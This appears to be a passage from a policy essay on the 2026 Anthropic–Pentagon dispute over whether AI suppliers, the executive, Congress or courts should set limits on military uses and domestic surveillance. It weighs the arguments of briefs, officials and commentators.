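Wei and Shu recommend state-owned software that records where incoming data came from, sends the task to one or more models and converts the answers to a common format. It then applies the state's rules and passes the result to an official, who can reject it. If a supplier withdraws, the software switches to another model or to a reduced service that planners have prepared. Wei and Shu propose that buyers test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

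A military that passed this test would have little reason to override a supplier's limits, because it could send the forbidden task to a different model. The argument from dependence is therefore a better reason to keep spare suppliers than to demand "any lawful use" from each of them. The spare model would still have to be one that will do the task, because the state's software can add a rule to a model but cannot remove a refusal that the maker trained into it.

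Depending on any frontier model is also a worry, with or without restrictions. At the D.C. Circuit's May hearing, Judge Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported. A supplier's published restrictions are among the few things a commander can know beforehand about a model's behavior.

Another argument for executive control is that most of a supplier's staff cannot see classified information. Whether an operation is justified may depend on intelligence about the threat, the alternatives and the legal authority behind it. Without that information, staff will sometimes forbid a use they would have approved if they had known the facts. This problem strengthens Michael's objection to phoning Anthropic for an exception during a mission.

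This is a strong argument against a company judging operations one at a time. But Anthropic's two limits were general rules, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. A rule against mass surveillance of residents is supposed to hold even when officials think they have a good secret reason to break it, because officials who want to break it will usually think they have one. Such a rule will occasionally forbid the right action. If it needs exceptions, someone with access to the secrets should grant them, and a judge is better placed to do that than a company.

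The phrase "any lawful use" implies another argument, that suppliers should drop their own restrictions because the Constitution, statutes and the laws of war already forbid the worst uses of AI. On this view, a restriction that repeats the law is unnecessary, and one that forbids something the law allows lets a company overrule elected legislators.

Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) raises a puzzle. If mass surveillance and today's autonomous weapons are already illegal, an "any lawful use" contract arguably excludes them, so it is odd that the two sides fought over stating the exclusion. The post's title suggests one explanation, that officials had such uses in mind, which the Pentagon denies. Officials may also have wanted to avoid arguing with a company about borderline cases. By one account, the quarrel began with a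 hypothetical question about automated missile defense, which might or might not count as lethal autonomous warfare. The worry about borderline cases is reasonable, though a written definition could have settled most of them.

The other half of the argument depends on legislators having chosen to allow whatever the law allows, which is often untrue of new technology. Nobody was selling location data from a million phones in 1986, so Congress did not decide then that agencies should be able to buy it.

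### The case for supplier limits

Anthropic's case for its weapons limit begins with its knowledge of its own product. A model's maker trains and tests it and sees how it fails for many different customers, so the maker should be able to rule out uses for which the model is not reliable enough. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). They agreed that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. Their agreement carries some weight because they build competing models and their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

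A maker that knows about a fault has a reason to warn the buyer, but it does not obviously have a right to decide how the buyer uses the product. An engine maker tells an air force how hard it can run an engine, and the air force decides whether to exceed that limit in a war. The Pentagon knows its weapons and its enemies better than Anthropic does, and it runs its own tests. Engineers can measure an engine's limits far more precisely than anyone can measure a language model's, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still suggests that the maker's knowledge should count as evidence in someone else's decision.

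The argument is also hard to reconcile with where Anthropic drew its line. Several human rights and technology groups, which filed a brief supporting neither side, argue in Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026) that a ban on fully autonomous warfare overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, which the Pentagon already uses. Anthropic supports partially autonomous weapons, according to Briefly's *Anthropic sues US over blacklisting; White House calls firm "radical left, woke"*. If Claude is too unreliable to choose a target alone, its suggestions can also mislead an officer who has only a minute to check them. Anthropic can reply that a person will catch some errors, but the same concern about reliability would justify limiting target suggestions when the person has no time to check them.

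Anthropic's supporters also appeal to a seller's freedom to decline work. They argue that a company may sell a model for some purposes and not others, even when the customer is the government, as long as it accepts that the government may buy elsewhere. TechNet and the other trade associations point out that the government has bought technology on commercial terms for decades. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026) makes a free-speech version of the argument, that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for declining to alter Claude's code. The Catholic theologians made a moral version and, according to Zeale, described the refusal as ethical responsibility.

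AFPI accepts part of this. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but says it cannot expect to benefit from being embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This is a fair complaint about a supplier that adds a restriction once its customer depends on it. It is much weaker against Anthropic, because its two restrictions were already in its policy when the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, and the Pentagon was the one that wanted to change the terms.

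The weakness of the freedom to refuse is that it protects bad decisions as well as good ones. It allowed Google to drop its 2018 pledges, and would allow a company to withhold a missile-defense tool because its owner disliked the president. This freedom justifies a company in setting limits, but gives the public no reason to rely on them.

On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argues that the law has not caught up with AI's ability to connect scattered records easily, and that suppliers should therefore restrict this use themselves until Congress acts. Irpan (2026), in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, calls the work of connecting records "friction" and says he would accept a less efficient government to preserve civil liberties. The employees' brief presents suppliers' restrictions as a safeguard while public law is absent.

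The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT show in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) how much location data is already available to the US government. US Special Operations Command bought access to a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. The military also acquired location data from the company X-Mode, which paid developers to put its code in their apps, including popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. Advisers to the director of national intelligence observed in 2022 that the government "would never have been permitted to compel billions of people" to carry trackers, yet smartphones have had that effect.

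A gap in the law is first a reason for Congress to act. A company that fills the gap decides a public question without public input, and its decision covers only its own customers. The limit it sets may also be unclear. The ACLU and CDT cite a New York Times report that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA, which may include Americans' messages obtained without a warrant. Supporters of supplier limits can concede all of this and still prefer a partial, temporary limit to none. They can add that the dispute drew Congress's attention, since the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed its rules on military AI less than four months after Anthropic refused.

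### The case for legislatures and courts

People should not have the final say on the limits of their own power. The executive wants to use the models, and the companies have sales and reputations at stake, so someone else should write and interpret the limits. In a brief quoted in Above the Law's *Former Judges Practically Begging D.C. Circuit To Do The Right Thing* (2026), 149 former judges made the argument for courts, writing that the judiciary's duty to keep the executive within its powers "does not go away" when the executive relies on national security statutes. Thayer agrees that the words "national security" should not end judicial review but disagrees about how closely judges should look.

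People who favor this kind of oversight often reject supplier vetoes too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) acknowledges that the Pentagon's power over supply-chain risks "deserves serious respect", but argues that Congress attached conditions to it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined that brief, thought the Pentagon should have canceled the contract and should have announced that such restrictions were unacceptable. He sided with the Pentagon on who sets the terms of use, but with Anthropic on the designation. Tillipman, the procurement scholar, criticizes both the government's dependence on its vendors and the "any lawful use" clause.

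Critics reply that legislators and judges are slow and know little about military operations. That would be a serious objection to having a judge approve each strike, but no one wants that. A legislature can set rules in advance, and a court can review conduct afterwards. For surveillance, American judges have approved individual orders beforehand since 1978, except in emergencies.

The other argument for outside oversight is based on secrecy. Governments keep most intelligence and military uses of AI secret, and voters can't punish officials for what they don't find out about. Elections therefore do little to control those uses, so someone outside the executive needs access to the facts. This undermines AFPI's claim that officials answer to voters, at least for programs voters don't know about.

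The Pentagon's promise to stay within the law does not make officials accountable for how they use AI. Accountability requires that an outsider can learn of the use, contest the legal reasoning and impose a consequence. The ACLU and CDT describe how each of these conditions has failed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, government lawyers secretly approved wiretapping without warrants, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. A law also let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials secretly interpreted "relevant" to cover the records of almost every phone call in the United States, and collected them for nearly a decade.

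Courts have rarely helped people affected by government surveillance. Even if people can show that the government probably watched them, the government can seek to have the case dismissed by claiming that the evidence is a state secret. In some criminal cases, investigators have built a second trail of evidence to hide the first, a practice known as "parallel construction".

But outside review can fail too. The surveillance court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of phone records, in secret and after hearing only from the government. The program ended in 2015, after a leak exposed it and Congress changed the law. This history supports review in which someone argues against the government and the court publishes its rulings where it can.

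Wei and Shu's design would log each prompt, the model's version, any human intervention and the result, so an inspector could reconstruct what an agency had done. But the operator would control the logs, so outsiders would still need a legal right to see them.

### Choosing another supplier and punishing a refusal

Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that the government may buy from whomever it likes. Zeale reports that the government described its treatment of Anthropic as exercising its right not to contract with the company. The former judges, quoted by KVIA, answered that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic". Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

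The government has a right to choose its suppliers so that it can get products that suit it. Switching to another product fully serves that purpose, so any further measure needs its own justification. One possible justification is that military contractors build other companies' models into their products, so the Pentagon could drop Claude and still depend on it through a contractor. That is a good reason to keep Claude out of contractors' military work, but not to end their unrelated business with Anthropic, as Hegseth demanded on X. The Pentagon could also have asked its contractors to use models without restrictions like Claude's, and it did not need to call Anthropic a security threat to do so.

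Many former officials objected to that designation. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was among the signers of a letter saying that risk designations exist to guard against "infiltration by foreign adversaries", according to Gizmodo. Newsday reports that 22 former senior military officials, including secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, supported Anthropic's request to block the designation. Some charter members of the Society for the Rule of Law joined another brief. The society's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) describes the designation as retaliation under a pretext.

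A defender of the Pentagon could argue that deterrence is legitimate, because other suppliers will make the same demands if they can refuse its terms without penalty. But the risk of losing a $200 million agreement already gives a supplier a reason to compromise. A heavier penalty also discourages suppliers from raising honest doubts about their products, which the Pentagon needs to hear. TechNet warned that companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. So far there is more evidence of companies giving up restrictions than giving up sales, since eight of them agreed within weeks to put their technology on classified networks.

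The D.C. Circuit has since held that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for refusing a contract term, which settles for now what one statute permits. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe a different threat. Even if the court read the statute correctly, Congress can still deny agencies this power over a company that has been open about its terms.

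### Whether states will always resist

Some people think it doesn't matter who should decide, because states will always resist outside limits on a powerful technology. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) comes close to this view, arguing that every technology with both civilian and military uses that has changed the balance of state power has come under government authority, and that AI is now doing the same.

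The prediction that governments will resist outside limits depends on what "resist" means. If it means objecting to a limit, the prediction is almost certainly true but uninformative, since most institutions object to new constraints. If it means refusing or evading the limit in the end, evidence can count against it. For example, American intelligence agencies rewrote their rules when the surveillance court turned them down in 2025, and France gave an independent commission more power after its highest administrative court ordered the change. Anyone who calls these cases delayed resistance should explain what would count as acceptance.

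For supplier limits, a government would provide good evidence against the prediction if it could buy an equally capable model without restrictions but kept the restricted one and let the supplier check how it was used. If an agency accepts a usage policy because no other model is as good, that shows only that it needs the model.

Supplier limits may be ineffective whether or not states resist them. If one company refuses a task, a government can hire a rival or run an open-weight model. Grogan favors open-weight models because no vendor can withdraw weights that a government already holds. He overstates how good they are, since the best are still some months behind the leading closed models. Many of the best also come from Chinese developers, as he notes, which makes them an awkward choice for an American agency under orders to prefer American AI.

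Open-weight models weaken supplier limits most in domestic surveillance, where American law also has its largest gaps. An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier can build profiles from purchased location records well enough. The lag matters much more in cyber operations, where the other side may have the newer model.

Suppliers could make themselves harder to replace by refusing together. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their executives to "stand together" and reject the Pentagon's demands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. Both companies signed with the Pentagon instead. Had they refused, the Pentagon could still have turned to xAI or to open-weight models, so a joint refusal would probably have delayed the disputed use and made it more expensive, but not prevented it.

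A refusal can also make a planned use public, even when the government can easily find another supplier. The Pentagon's interest in purchased data about Americans became national news because a company would not sign a contract. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't need a supplier's agreement, so the public may never hear of a similar plan.
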